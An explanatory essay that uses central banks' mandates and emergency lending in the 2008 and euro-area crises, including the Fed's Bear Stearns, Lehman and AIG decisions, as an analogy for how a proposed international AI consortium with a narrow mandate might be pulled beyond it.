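# Central banks in the 2008 and euro crises as an analogy for an AI consortium with a narrow mandate

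## Central bank mandates, tools and independence

Governments often create a public body for one limited purpose and expect it to keep to that purpose. Independent central banks are the best-known test of whether such a body can do so in an emergency, when it alone has the means to act. They issue money and set their own policy towards a legal goal, free of day-to-day political control. In the 2008 financial crisis and the euro-area debt crisis that followed, they made loans, bought assets and, in Europe, set conditions for governments. Elected officials usually do that work, or at least vote on it.

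The same question arises for an AI consortium, a proposed international body that would develop the most advanced AI for several governments and under their oversight. Its founders might limit it to building and testing such systems. But if nobody else had systems as capable, governments facing a large cyberattack or an epidemic could well ask it for help that the founders never planned for. Central banks are a useful test case because they had both a narrow mandate (a legal task limited to one or a few stated goals) and a unique tool (a capability that no other body can supply in time), and because there is a long public record of what they did under pressure. How far the comparison holds depends first on what the tool was and how narrow the mandates really were.

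### How a central bank creates money

In *Fiscal, Monetary and Macroprudential Regimes* (2022), Paul Tucker calls a central bank a machine for issuing money, and puts that ahead of any goal or limit set by a legislature. Tucker is a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, and much of the theory in this field comes from his work on unelected power.

The mechanism is easiest to follow on a balance sheet, which lists what an institution owns (its assets) and what it owes (its liabilities). Money appears there as a debt. *Money in the modern economy* (McLeay, Radia and Thomas, 2014) describes three kinds: banknotes are IOUs from the central bank to the public, deposits are IOUs from commercial banks to their customers, and reserves are IOUs from the central bank to commercial banks. Reserves are in effect the accounts that commercial banks hold at the central bank. Only the central bank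 can issue base money, which consists of notes, coin and reserves.

Most money consists of commercial bank deposits, which made up 97% of the money held by the public in Britain at the end of 2013. *Money creation in the modern economy* (McLeay, Radia and Thomas, 2014) explains how banks create these deposits by lending. When a bank grants a £200,000 mortgage, it credits the borrower's account with £200,000 of new money and records a loan of the same size, rather than handing over other customers' savings. Banks then need reserves to pay one another and to meet withdrawals. In normal times, the central bank supplies as many reserves as banks ask for, in exchange for other assets, and steers the economy through the interest rate on reserves.

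In a crisis, the central bank can use the same bookkeeping on a much larger scale. To lend £1 billion to a bank, it adds £1 billion to that bank's reserve account and records the new reserves as a liability and the loan as an asset. Nobody has to save or lend the money first. The central bank also creates reserves when it buys assets. If it buys a bond from a pension fund, the fund's bank receives new reserves and credits the fund with a new deposit. Large bond purchases meant to lower long-term interest rates are called quantitative easing.

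A finance ministry that wanted to lend the same £1 billion would have to tax or borrow for it, within the limits its parliament had set. The central bank's tool is unique mainly because it is faster. But creating too much money causes inflation, and a central bank can create only its own currency. Its balance sheet is also part of the state's, so the public bears the loss if a borrower fails to repay.

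### The lender of last resort

A bank owes its depositors money on demand, but most of its assets are loans that borrowers repay over years. If many depositors want their money on the same day, the bank has to sell assets quickly, often for less than they are worth, and a sound bank can become insolvent within a day. Each depositor therefore has good reason to withdraw once the others do. A central bank can stop such a run because it issues the money that depositors want. It acts as lender of last resort when it lends during a panic to sound institutions that cannot borrow elsewhere.

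Walter Bagehot, editor of *The Economist*, gave the classic account of the lender of last resort in *Lombard Street* (1873). Later economists summarized his advice as a rule: lend freely, to sound borrowers, on good collateral, at a high rate. Lending freely ends the panic, since nobody needs to run from a bank that can always find cash. Lending only to sound borrowers lets unsound firms fail. Collateral, which is property the lender may keep if the borrower does not repay, protects the public from loss. The high rate turns away anyone who could borrow elsewhere and gives the rest a reason to repay early.

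The rule is hard to apply in a panic because the price of collateral depends partly on whether the central bank will lend against it. It can therefore be impossible to tell an insolvent borrower from one that is merely short of cash. Economists also disagree about how far the role should extend. The American economist Marvin Goodfriend wanted central banks to do little more than exchange money for short-term Treasury bills. Tucker points out that, under this approach, a solvent bank that could not get reserves through those exchanges would go bankrupt.

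Tucker thinks that a central bank cannot avoid being the lender of last resort, and his reasoning suggests that its mandate will be hard to keep narrow. Customers treat several kinds of assets as perfectly safe, including bank deposits, shares in money market funds, and the best-protected slices of bundled risky loans. When they lose confidence in a large class of such assets, the state tends to step in, often through the central bank, even if it had said that it would not. If Tucker is right, more firms become possible borrowers every time the financial industry invents another substitute for money, even if no legislature votes for the change.

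### The case for independence

*Central Bank Independence* (Wilkins, 2026) defines independence as operational freedom to use lawful tools to pursue a clear public mandate, paired with hard accountability.

The standard answer comes from a 1977 paper by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. Robert Barro and David Gordon published a compact version in 1983. In it, inflation of π per cent does society harm worth aπ²/2, while inflation above the expected rate, πᵉ, brings extra output and jobs worth b(π − πᵉ). Firms and workers first agree wages based on πᵉ, and the government then picks π. Whatever people expected, the government's best choice is π = b/a, the point at which the harm from a little more inflation equals the benefit.

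With a = 1 and b = 3, the government does best by choosing 3% inflation if people expect none. This brings a benefit of 9 and a loss of 4.5. But people can work this out in advance, so they expect 3%. The surprise disappears, and society bears the loss of 4.5 with no extra jobs. A binding promise of zero inflation would leave everyone better off, but once wages are set the government would want to break it. Economists call this time inconsistency. It arises here even though the government is honest, competent and trying to serve the public throughout.

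Delegating to an independent body is supposed to make politicians' promise about inflation believable. The economist Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that politicians who cannot keep that promise may not keep a promise to leave the central bank alone either. They can, for instance, appoint an ally. Tucker's example is Arthur Burns, the Federal Reserve chairman who put Richard Nixon's 1972 re-election ahead of the goals set in law.

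Tucker answers the objection with an idea from Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini, who modelled officials as people who want esteem for accomplishing the task they were given. Such officials will resist politicians if the task is their main source of esteem. A central banker known for fighting climate change may not much mind a poor reputation on inflation. On this account, each new task weakens the incentive that makes independence work, so Tucker concludes that a central bank should have as few functions as possible, with goals that the public can check.

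He adds the constitutional argument that surprise inflation is a tax, and in a constitutional democracy a representative assembly approves taxes. If a government owes 1,000 and prices rise 5% more than lenders expected, it repays money worth about 952 at the prices they expected, and they lose the other 48 without a vote. Ministers who controlled the money supply could impose this tax without the assembly's approval, so they are the last people who should have that control.

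Both arguments are about inflation and apply poorly to rescue lending. Inflation figures are published every month, and anyone can compare them with a target. Financial stability, as Wilkins observes, has several goals at once, mistakes can take years to surface, and success often means that a crisis did not happen. A reason for keeping one tax out of ministers' hands also does not justify letting unelected officials decide which firms receive public credit. In *The institutional form of independent central banks* (2026), Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, accepts that time inconsistency cannot fully explain why people should trust such a body. He bases its legitimacy on Parliament's power to set and change its objectives and powers, which makes that legitimacy depend heavily on what the law provides.

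### The mandates in 2007

The European Central Bank (ECB) entered the crisis with a mandate almost entirely limited to price stability, while the Federal Reserve had a broader one.

In 2008, the ECB worked under the EC Treaty. Article 105 made price stability its primary objective and required it to support the Community's general economic policies only where this did not endanger price stability. The treaty gave the ECB a limited role in financial stability, which was to "contribute to the smooth conduct of policies" pursued by other authorities. It did not list acting as lender of last resort among the ECB's basic tasks.

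They were much firmer about governments. Article 101 barred the ECB and the national central banks from giving any public authority an overdraft or other credit, and from buying debt directly from one. Without this ban on monetary financing, a government could have spent new money instead of taxing or borrowing, and in a currency union part of the resulting inflation would have fallen on its neighbours. The ban did not cover bonds that the ECB bought later from investors. Article 103 added that neither the Community nor any member state would be liable for another state's debts. Only Article 100 left an opening for emergency aid, which the Council, made up of national ministers, could grant to a country in severe difficulty because of events beyond its control.

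Article 108 forbade the ECB to take instructions from any government, and forbade governments to try to influence it. Changing these rules required every member state to agree.

The Federal Reserve began with a different purpose. Before 1913, the supply of cash in the United States could hardly expand. Every autumn farmers needed money to pay field hands, banks ran short, interest rates jumped, and a small failure at the wrong moment could grow into a panic. *The Political Origins of Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act* (Sastry, 2018) traces the new system to the Panic of 1907. The opening of the *Federal Reserve Act* (U.S. Congress, 1913) lists "an elastic currency" among its aims. Under the Act, a bank that held a merchant's promise to pay $100 in thirty days could sell it to a Reserve Bank for slightly less than $100 in new money, so the supply of cash grew with trade and shrank again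 afterwards.

Congress later gave the Federal Reserve goals for the whole economy. Senator Hubert Humphrey wanted explicit employment targets, government jobs if the country missed them, and a larger role for the president in monetary policy. Congress debated such plans but adopted a more modest mandate in 1977 (Richmond Fed, 2011). The Federal Reserve's *Section 2A. Monetary policy objectives* lists "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates". Americans call these three goals the dual mandate, on the view that moderate rates follow from the first two. Congress did not rank the goals or define stable prices. The Fed itself interprets stable prices as 2% inflation, a figure it has published only since 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve's Mandate* (2026).

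### Section 13(3)

The Fed also had an emergency lending power with no counterpart in the ECB's treaty. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, as posted on the Fed's website in August 2008, allowed a Reserve Bank to lend to "any individual, partnership, or corporation" in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if at least five members of the Board of Governors voted for it. The Reserve Bank had to be satisfied with the security and have evidence that the borrower could not get adequate credit from other banks.

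Measured against Bagehot's rule, this was loose. It contained no test of whether the borrower was sound and no demand for a high rate, although Congress had required a penalty rate in a similar power for member banks a few months earlier. It set no ceiling on the amount, and neither the Treasury nor Congress had to approve a loan. (Congress tightened the terms in 2010.)

The power dates from July 1932, during the Depression. *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers*, by Wheelock, presents it as Congress's response to a request from the Fed. Sastry's archival account is more complicated, and more convincing because it draws on the Board's own minutes. Charles Hamlin, a Board member, telephoned Senator Carter Glass on 9 July without telling his colleagues. Glass attached Hamlin's proposal to a road-spending bill two days later, and both houses had passed it by 16 July. The rest of the Board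 strongly disapproved of the haste. The Senate had limited the power to two years, but Glass removed the limit in the final negotiations. He told Hamlin that he had accepted the limit with the "fixed purpose" of making the power permanent later.

The 1932 version covered only the kinds of paper that member banks could already sell to the Fed, chiefly short-term trade bills, a limit that was gone by 2008. The Board at first read even this limited power narrowly. Adolph Miller, one of its members, argued that the Board should assume no authority that Congress had not clearly given unless the law could not practicably work without it. His colleagues kept the broader reading available for later use. Sastry concludes that Congress meant the loans for ordinary businesses, and the Board ruled at the time that "corporations" did not include banks.

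The Reserve Banks made 123 loans under the section in four years, totaling $1.5 million. The Board activated it again in 1966 and 1969, in case savings institutions needed credit, but Wheelock records that no loans followed. It then went unused until 2008.

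## The line between monetary, credit and fiscal policy

Section 13(3) allowed unelected officials to lend public money to almost any company. Such a loan could be ordinary central banking or a spending decision that belongs to a legislature, depending on where monetary policy ends and fiscal policy (a government's taxes, spending and borrowing) begins. The clearest test is in Goodfriend's *Central Banking in the Credit Turmoil* (2009), an assessment of the Fed's conduct written during the crisis.

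### Goodfriend's test

Goodfriend sorts a central bank's actions by what it buys and how it pays. Monetary policy changes the amount of base money, and the central bank carries it out by buying or selling Treasuries, the US government's own bonds and bills. Credit policy leaves the amount of base money alone and changes what the central bank owns. It replaces Treasuries with loans to private borrowers or to public bodies other than the Treasury. (Goodfriend has a separate category, interest rate policy, for changes in the interest that the central bank pays on reserves.)

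The distinction matters because of where the interest goes. The Fed returns almost all the interest on its Treasuries to the Treasury, about $30 billion in 2006, and keeps only enough to cover its expenses. When the Fed buys a Treasury bond with new reserves, the government therefore gets back nearly all the interest it pays on that bond. The government receives the gain from creating money, and Congress decides how to use it.

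If the Fed instead sells a Treasury bond and lends the proceeds to a company, a private investor holds the bond and keeps the interest. The government is in the same position as if it had itself borrowed from that investor and lent to the company. This is why Goodfriend describes credit policy as debt-financed fiscal policy.

He accepts that monetary policy has fiscal effects too. Reserves that pay less than the market rate of interest are a tax on the banks that hold them. But he claims that a central bank that buys only Treasuries leaves elected officials to decide who gets public money.

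### A loan that goes bad

Suppose a central bank has issued 800 of base money and holds 800 in Treasuries, which pay 3% interest. For simplicity, it has no capital or running costs and pays nothing on reserves. In case (a), it buys another 100 of Treasuries with new reserves. In case (b), it sells 100 of Treasuries and lends the proceeds to a firm, which repays only 70. The central bank then buys Treasuries with the 70.

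| | Start | (a) Buys 100 of Treasuries | (b) Sells 100 and lends it | (b) Firm repays 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasuries held | 800 | 900 | 700 | 770 |
| Loan to the firm | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Base money issued | 800 | 900 | 800 | 800 |
| Assets minus base money | 0 | 0 | 0 | −30 |
| Yearly Treasury interest passed to the government | 24 | 27 | 21 | 23.1 |

In case (a), the government receives an extra 3 a year and the public takes no risk on any firm. The danger is inflation, if the central bank has created more money than people want to hold.

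In case (b), people who hold money lose nothing, because the 800 of base money keeps its value. The investors who bought the Treasuries lose nothing either, since the government still pays them. The loss falls on the government, whose yearly income from the central bank drops permanently from 24 to 23.1. At an interest rate of 3%, losing 0.9 a year forever is the same as losing 30 today. The government has to spend less, tax more or borrow more, so the public bears the loss of 30. The central bank's officials chose to take that risk without legislators voting on the loan.

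If the firm had instead repaid the loan in full after a year at 5% interest, the loan would have earned 5, compared with 3 from the Treasuries, and the government would have been 2 better off. But the officials would still have staked 100 of public money on one firm.

The central bank could have paid for the loan with new reserves instead of selling Treasuries. Base money would then have risen to 900 and fallen to 830 when the firm repaid 70. With Treasuries of 800, the shortfall would again be 30. Goodfriend calls this a combination of monetary and credit policy. *From the "Lender of Last Resort" to "Too Big to Fail"* (2024), by former Richmond Fed president Jeffrey Lacker, uses the same definition. By Goodfriend's count, new reserves paid for about $800 billion of the more than $1.3 trillion of credit the Fed had extended by April 2009. The rest was pure credit policy, including the loan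 of roughly $29 billion that helped JP Morgan Chase take over the investment bank Bear Stearns.

The loan in case (b) is a quasi-fiscal action, meaning one by which a central bank has the effect of public spending, taxation or subsidy without a legislative vote. The term is broader than credit policy because a central bank can also tax. Tucker links the "latent quasi-fiscal powers" of central banks to their ability to impose an inflation tax in his slides for a 2018 talk, *Unelected Power*.

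### Tucker's line

*The Political Economy of Central Bank Balance Sheet Management* (Tucker, 2016) starts from much the same accounting but reaches a looser conclusion. It treats the central bank and the finance ministry as managers of the state's single balance sheet. When the central bank buys government bonds, the state owes more in central bank money and less in bonds. When the central bank buys company debt, the state's balance sheet grows and takes on new risks.

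Those purchases do not necessarily make the state's finances riskier overall, because if they revive the economy, the government may collect more tax and pay out less in benefits. But an unelected central banker has decided which risks the state should run, when elected politicians would otherwise decide.

Tucker describes a range of views about how much of this balance sheet central bankers should control. At the minimalist end, a central bank only exchanges money for short-term Treasury bills, so once interest rates reach zero, it can only make statements about future rates. At the maximalist end, it manages the whole balance sheet as it sees fit. It could sign contracts that pay chosen groups of households in bad times, or tax harmful activities. Tucker says nobody advocates this and that it would be incompatible with democracy.

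Tucker thinks that, between these extremes, the line separating monetary from fiscal policy is a convention. Economists can estimate how a bond purchase will affect spending or prices, but those estimates do not determine which officials should be allowed to order one. Each society has to choose where to draw the line, and Tucker wants it to do so openly and in advance.

He names Goodfriend as a minimalist, but Goodfriend's 2009 paper is less strict. It recommends buying long-term Treasuries when interest rates are at zero, and it allows occasional emergency loans to solvent banks.

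Quantitative easing is a good test of whether the line is a convention. Tucker points out that buying a long-term government bond with new money is equivalent to the central bank buying short-term bills while the government issues more bills to buy back a long-term bond. Finance ministries normally choose between long and short borrowing. They can also partly offset the central bank's purchases by selling more long-term bonds, which Tucker thinks happened in the United States. In Britain, the Treasury agreed in 2009 not to change its borrowing strategy in response to the Bank of England's purchases, and to cover any losses on them.

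Under Goodfriend's test, the whole purchase of a ten-year government bond is monetary policy. Lacker notes that a stricter definition would count buying anything except short-term Treasury bills as credit policy, and some economists who share Lacker's general outlook want the Fed to hold only bills. Since economists with similar views disagree about how to treat the ten-year bond, Tucker is probably right that the line is a choice.

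Goodfriend's version is still more practical because anyone can apply it by looking at what the central bank owns. A convention works only if somebody has written it down clearly, and officials in an emergency have a strong incentive to interpret a vague one loosely.

### Credit risk, choice and redistribution

People who call a central bank's action fiscal may be objecting to credit risk (the chance that a borrower will not repay), choice among borrowers (officials selecting who gets credit), or redistribution (making some people better off at the expense of others). The loan in case (b) involved all three, but an action often involves only one or two.

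The Fed took little credit risk when it bought mortgage bonds, but the purchases still involved a choice among borrowers. The law allowed the Fed to buy bonds with a government guarantee, and such guarantees existed for bundles of home loans but not for bundles of business loans. Tucker therefore thinks the purchases probably favored households over firms.

A central bank can also take credit risk while making few choices. Tucker suggests that if it must buy private debt, it should buy as wide a range as possible and pick individual bonds by formula. He would prefer it to lend to private firms against a broad mix of securities, because those firms would then choose which securities to hold.

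Redistribution can happen without any private borrower. In the 2010s, some central banks set negative interest rates, which meant charging commercial banks for holding reserves. Several charged for only part of each bank's reserves. Suppose a bank holds 1,000 in reserves and the rate is −0.5%. The bank would pay 5 a year if the charge applied to all its reserves, but only 0.25 if it applied to the last 50, leaving the bank 4.75 better off. The effect on market interest rates should eventually be similar, because banks respond to the cost of holding one more unit of reserves. Tucker calls the exemption a tax and distributional policy, and he thinks the government should have to approve it beforehand.

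Governments can take over the credit risk by promising to cover the central bank's losses, but the central bank still has to choose the borrowers. That choice may well be the harder problem for an independent body, since every firm it turns down has a grievance. Money and Banking's *The Fed Goes to War*, a 2020 commentary on the Fed's pandemic lending, argues that "picking winners and losers" is a job for fiscal authorities.

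In *Understanding How Central Banks Use Their Balance Sheets*, Cecchetti and Tucker (2021) similarly consider the ECB's targeted loans a fiscal operation, because they subsidise credit to chosen borrowers. The ECB offered banks loans at rates as low as −1% if they lent the money on to businesses, or to households for purposes other than mortgages.

### Four hard cases

#### A loan to a solvent bank

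In his 2009 paper, Goodfriend treats lending to solvent banks as credit policy, but of a kind that a central bank may keep doing if the loans are small and temporary. In *The Elusive Promise of Independent Central Banking* (2012), he argues that the Bank of England's lending in nineteenth-century panics was monetary policy. The public wanted more banknotes for a while, and the Bank supplied them in exchange for very safe assets. Two of its largest borrowers in the panic of 1866 collapsed, but it was still fully protected against loss.

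Goodfriend's two positions are compatible because the classification depends on what happens to the total amount of money. If the central bank lends 100 and sells Treasuries worth 100 at the same time, it has only moved reserves from the rest of the banking system to the borrower, which he counts as credit policy.

Tucker's objection to letting solvent banks go bankrupt applies here too, because a sound bank can run short of reserves when the banks that hold them are too frightened to lend, even if there are plenty in total.

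#### A loan to a bank that may be insolvent

Good collateral can protect the central bank and still leave the public worse off. Suppose a bank has assets worth 100. It owes 80 to depositors insured by a public fund and 40 to uninsured depositors, and the two groups' claims rank equally. If regulators close the bank today, each group recovers five-sixths of what it is owed from the assets. The uninsured depositors lose about 6.7, and the insurance fund pays about 13.3 to cover the insured depositors' shortfall.

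Now suppose the central bank first lends the bank 40 against its best assets, and the uninsured depositors withdraw the money. When the bank fails, the central bank recovers its 40 from the collateral. That leaves 60 of assets to cover 80 of insured deposits, so the fund pays 20. The central bank has lost nothing, but its loan has moved a loss of 6.7 from the uninsured depositors to the public fund.

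Lacker writes that from the mid-1960s Fed loans helped regulators delay closing failing banks, which gave uninsured creditors time to withdraw their money. Tucker would forbid lending to a fundamentally insolvent firm, even in an emergency. The rule is sensible, but solvency is hard to judge in a panic, and the same loan might save a bank whose assets are really worth more than its debts.

#### Government bonds in a frozen market

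In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, dealers stopped trading freely even in government bonds. The Fed bought more than $1 trillion of Treasuries in about four weeks, according to *A monetary lifeline*, a report by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Under Goodfriend's test, buying Treasuries with new reserves is plainly monetary policy.

Cecchetti and Tucker instead classify operations by purpose. They separate monetary policy, which aims to change total spending, from lending of last resort, support for chosen borrowers and emergency finance for governments. Their fifth category, market maker of last resort, covers buying assets to get a market working again. A purchase of government bonds could be monetary policy, market-making or government finance, and it would look the same on the balance sheet when it was made. The difference should appear later, because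 a market maker is supposed to sell the bonds once trading recovers.

Tucker thinks the purchases of spring 2020 were really market-making, and that central banks could have bought much less and sold the bonds back. Keeping the bonds had a fiscal cost even though they carried almost no credit risk. If a government borrows 100 for ten years at a fixed 1%, and the central bank buys the bond with reserves that pay the policy rate, the state as a whole pays 4 a year instead of 1 when that rate rises to 4%.

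His claim that smaller purchases would have worked is harder to check. Cecchetti and Tucker note that the Fed had authority to buy $750 billion of corporate debt in 2020 but never held more than $14 billion, because the announcement calmed the market. But the Fed was also buying enormous quantities of Treasuries at the time, so the announcement may not have been the only cause.

#### One country's bonds within a currency union

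Goodfriend designed his test for a country with one treasury and one central bank. If that country's government repays only 70 of the 100 it owes the central bank, it saves 30 as the borrower but loses 30 as the central bank's owner, so the loss stays within the state.

In a currency union, each member has its own treasury. Suppose the common central bank buys bonds worth 100 from one member, and that member bears 20% of any losses. If the member repays only 70, it saves 30 but bears 6 of the loss, and taxpayers in the other countries bear the remaining 24. Unlike the purchase of Treasuries in case (a), this purchase involves credit risk, a choice among borrowers and possible redistribution between countries. Buying every member's bonds in fixed proportions would remove most of the choice but leave the credit risk.

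Mario Draghi, the ECB's president, promised in 2012 to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and the ECB offered to buy the bonds of governments under pressure. Cecchetti and Tucker classify the offer as market-making and note that the ECB bought no bonds under it. But a guarantee carries risk even if nobody claims on it. If investors were selling only because they expected others to sell, the ECB was restoring a market, but if they had correctly judged that a government could not repay, the offer subsidized that government at the other members' risk.

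## What the Federal Reserve did in 2008

Between December 2007 and the spring of 2009, the Federal Reserve lent to banks, securities firms, an insurer, carmakers' finance companies and foreign central banks, often with only a few days to decide. Congress later ordered its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to examine the emergency programs. The dates, legal grounds and sums below come from GAO's *Federal Reserve System* (2011).

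| Announced | What the Fed did | Section of the Federal Reserve Act | Peak outstanding, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2007 | Auctioned loans to banks | 10B | 493 |
| 12 December 2007 | Opened dollar swap lines with foreign central banks | 14 | 586 |
| 11 March 2008 | Lent Treasury securities to dealers | 14 and 13(3) | 236 |
| 14 March 2008 | Made a bridge loan to Bear Stearns | 13(3) | 13 |
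| 16 March 2008 | Financed Bear Stearns's mortgage assets (Maiden Lane) | 13(3) | 29 |
| 16 March 2008 | Lent cash to dealers overnight | 13(3) | 130 |
| 16 September 2008 | Opened a credit line for the insurer AIG | 13(3) | 72 |
| 19 September 2008 | Financed purchases from money market funds | 13(3) | 152 |
| 7 October 2008 | Bought companies' short-term debt | 13(3) | 348 |
| 10 November 2008 | Financed AIG-related assets (Maiden Lane II and III) | 13(3) | 20 and 24 |
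| 25 November 2008 | Lent to buyers of securities backed by consumer loans | 13(3) | 48 |
| 25 November 2008 | Began a program to buy mortgage bonds | 14 | 1,250 (total bought) |

Section 10B covers loans to banks, and section 14 covers dealings in open markets. Only section 13(3) required the Board of Governors to find that there was an emergency.

### Bear Stearns

The trouble began in August 2007, when banks could not tell which of them had lost heavily on American mortgages and became unwilling to make one another loans of a month or longer. The Fed lowered the interest rate on its ordinary loans to banks, but few banks took them, because borrowing from the central bank might look like a sign of distress. In December, the Fed began to auction loans. Many banks borrowed at the same time and waited three days for the money, so taking a loan was a much weaker sign that a bank was in trouble.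 These loans were still ordinary lender-of-last-resort work, under powers that Congress had clearly granted.

On 11 March 2008, the Fed offered to lend Treasury securities to primary dealers, the firms that trade directly with it, and to accept private mortgage bonds as collateral. The Board decided that its ordinary powers did not cover this, so it used section 13(3). It used the section again three days later for Bear Stearns.

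As an investment bank, Bear Stearns could not normally borrow from the Fed. In March 2008, many of its lenders stopped lending to it within a few days, even against high-quality securities. Late on Thursday 13 March, its managers told the New York Fed that they would probably file for bankruptcy the next day. On Friday, the Federal Reserve Board approved a $12.9 billion loan, made through JP Morgan Chase and secured by $13.8 billion of Bear Stearns's assets. Bear Stearns repaid it on Monday with almost $4 million in interest.

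The loan gave the Fed a weekend to find a buyer. Only JP Morgan was willing to stand behind Bear Stearns's short-term debts, and on Sunday morning JP Morgan's chief executive said the merger would be possible only if someone took certain mortgage assets off Bear Stearns's books. The New York Fed agreed to lend up to $30 billion against those assets, with no claim on JP Morgan if they proved to be worth less than the loan. The Board also let JP Morgan leave Bear Stearns's assets out of its capital calculations for 18 months, which was valuable to the bank and cost the Fed no money.

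The first agreement nearly collapsed because Bear Stearns's shareholders objected to the price of $2 a share. The New York Fed used the renegotiation to improve its terms. Under the final deal of 24 March, a new company called Maiden Lane bought Bear Stearns assets for about $30 billion. The New York Fed lent it $28.82 billion, and JP Morgan lent it $1.15 billion and agreed to take the first losses. Leaving interest aside, if the assets had brought in $27 billion, JP Morgan would have lost its $1.15 billion and the Fed about $1.8 billion. If they had brought in $33 billion, the Fed would have kept the gain of about $3 billion. Goodfriend therefore regards the loan as effectively a purchase, and so as fiscal policy.

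No other public body had both the money and the authority to do this over a weekend. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervised investment banks but could not lend to them. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation could wind up a failing bank but not a securities firm. The Treasury had no money from Congress for the purpose. It sent the Fed a letter acknowledging that any loss might reduce the Fed's payments to the Treasury, which was already true. In *The Federal Reserve's Balance Sheet*, Bernanke (2009), then the Fed's chairman, defended the rescues of Bear Stearns and AIG, saying that the Fed had carried them out "only because no reasonable alternative was available".

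In a speech in April 2008, Paul Volcker, who had chaired the Fed from 1979 to 1987, said that the Fed had gone to "the very edge of its lawful and implied powers". He thought investors would take the loan as an implied promise of similar help in future, and that the Fed had stretched Bagehot's rule about good collateral as far as it could go.

### Lehman Brothers

That expectation lasted until September. Over the weekend of 13 and 14 September, officials failed to find a buyer for Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank with heavy losses on property. On Sunday, the Fed agreed to accept shares and bonds with poor credit ratings as collateral for its overnight loans to dealers, one of which was Lehman's own securities business. But the Fed did not lend enough to keep the parent company alive, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday.

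Bernanke and other officials have since maintained that they had no legal authority to save Lehman because it lacked adequate collateral for the loan it needed. Laurence Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, spent four years studying the question. In *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2016), he argues that the Fed did have the authority, and that a supposed lack of it was not the reason officials decided against a rescue.

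The argument about motive has good evidence behind it. Ball used the records of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission and the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner. Both could compel people to hand over documents, and they interviewed hundreds of people. In *Fed Discussions of Collateral and Liquidity Support*, Ball (2018) reports that before the bankruptcy Fed officials talked at length about lending to Lehman, but hardly at all about whether its collateral was adequate or whether the law allowed a loan. They raised those points only afterwards. People who believe a loan is illegal do not usually spend days discussing how to make it, although it is possible that everyone took the legal limit for granted.

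It is harder to settle whether the Fed had the authority to lend to Lehman. Section 13(3) did not define adequate security and left that judgment to the Reserve Bank. If officials honestly thought Lehman's assets were worth too little, the law did bar the loan. But they valued the assets themselves, in a week when few people would buy such assets at any price. Two days later, the New York Fed accepted AIG's ownership of its insurance subsidiaries as security, although nobody could be sure what those would sell for either. Still, AIG owned profitable insurers that it could sell, while much of Lehman's wealth was in property and securities that were losing value. A lawyer could probably have defended either decision.

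*Could the Fed have Rescued Lehman Brothers?*, a short note on Ball's paper at niepelt.ch, quotes him as naming Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson as the main decision-maker, although Paulson had no legal power over the Fed's lending. Ball thinks strong political opposition to rescues influenced Paulson, and that neither he nor the Fed fully foresaw the damage. If that is correct, the Fed's legal right to decide for itself made little difference the weekend before Lehman's bankruptcy, because a minister in an elected government made the choice without needing to issue a formal order.

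### AIG and the Starr case

American International Group (AIG) was one of the world's largest insurers, and two of its businesses were running out of cash. One had promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage-linked bonds, under contracts called credit default swaps, and had to hand over more collateral as those bonds fell in value. The other, run through AIG's life insurers, had lent out securities for cash and invested the cash in mortgage bonds, and the borrowers now wanted their cash back.

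In September, AIG tried and failed to raise private money. State insurance regulators stopped its subsidiaries from lending to the parent company. On 15 September, rating agencies downgraded its debt, so it had to find another $20 billion. Its shares fell to $4.76, from $22.76 a week earlier. The next day, with the Treasury's full support, the Board authorized a credit line of up to $85 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Turmoil*, the Fed supervised neither AIG nor Bear Stearns, so it was lending to firms whose risks it had never been able to limit.

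The terms were severe. AIG paid at least 12% interest on what it borrowed, 8.5% a year on the unused credit, and an upfront fee of $1.7 billion. It also had to give the government a 79.9% stake, which the New York Fed placed in a trust for the Treasury's benefit. Bagehot wanted a high rate so that borrowers would look elsewhere first, but AIG had no other lender.

In November, AIG was again close to failure, and the Fed cut the interest rate on its loan to the company by 5.5 percentage points. By then, Congress had given the Treasury money, and the Treasury bought $40 billion of AIG's preferred shares. AIG used the proceeds to repay part of that loan.

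The Fed also financed two new companies to buy the assets that had caused AIG's trouble. Maiden Lane II bought mortgage bonds from AIG's life insurers. Maiden Lane III paid $29.3 billion for bonds whose losses AIG had promised to cover. Most of the sellers were large banks. The payments and the collateral the sellers already held gave them roughly the full face value of their bonds. They would probably have received less if AIG had gone bankrupt. The Fed in effect chose to spare AIG's trading partners a loss, a kind of decision that a legislature or a bankruptcy court normally makes.

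Starr International, a large AIG shareholder run by the company's former chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, sued the government in 2011. It argued that section 13(3) let the Fed charge interest on a loan but not demand ownership of the borrower. In June 2015, Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims agreed that the Fed had exceeded its authority. He awarded no damages, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and the shares would have been worthless.

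Both sides appealed. In May 2017, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled that any claim over the stake belonged to AIG itself, so Starr had no right to bring it. AIG had already decided not to sue. The appeals court set aside Wheeler's finding without deciding whether the Fed could lawfully take the stake. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018, so there is no binding judgment on that question.

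The case suggests that courts are a weak check on emergency lending. A firm that has just escaped bankruptcy has little reason to sue its rescuer, and its shareholders may have no right to sue. Even a plaintiff who wins on the law may struggle to show a loss.

### The rescue bill

Some leading members of Congress immediately criticized the AIG loan as a questionable use of taxpayers' money. According to Goodfriend, Bernanke then told Paulson that the Fed could do no more and that the Treasury had to go to Congress, a step Paulson had apparently resisted for months. The two men met congressional leaders on the evening of Thursday 18 September. By the weekend, they had the outline of a bill that would let the Treasury spend $700 billion on what became the Troubled Asset Relief Program.

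On 29 September, the House of Representatives rejected the bill by 228 votes to 205, and share prices plunged. The Senate passed an expanded version by 74 to 25 two days later. On 3 October, the House passed it by 263 to 171 and President George W. Bush signed it. The bill became law 15 days after the evening meeting, whereas the Fed had announced the AIG loan one day after the downgrade.

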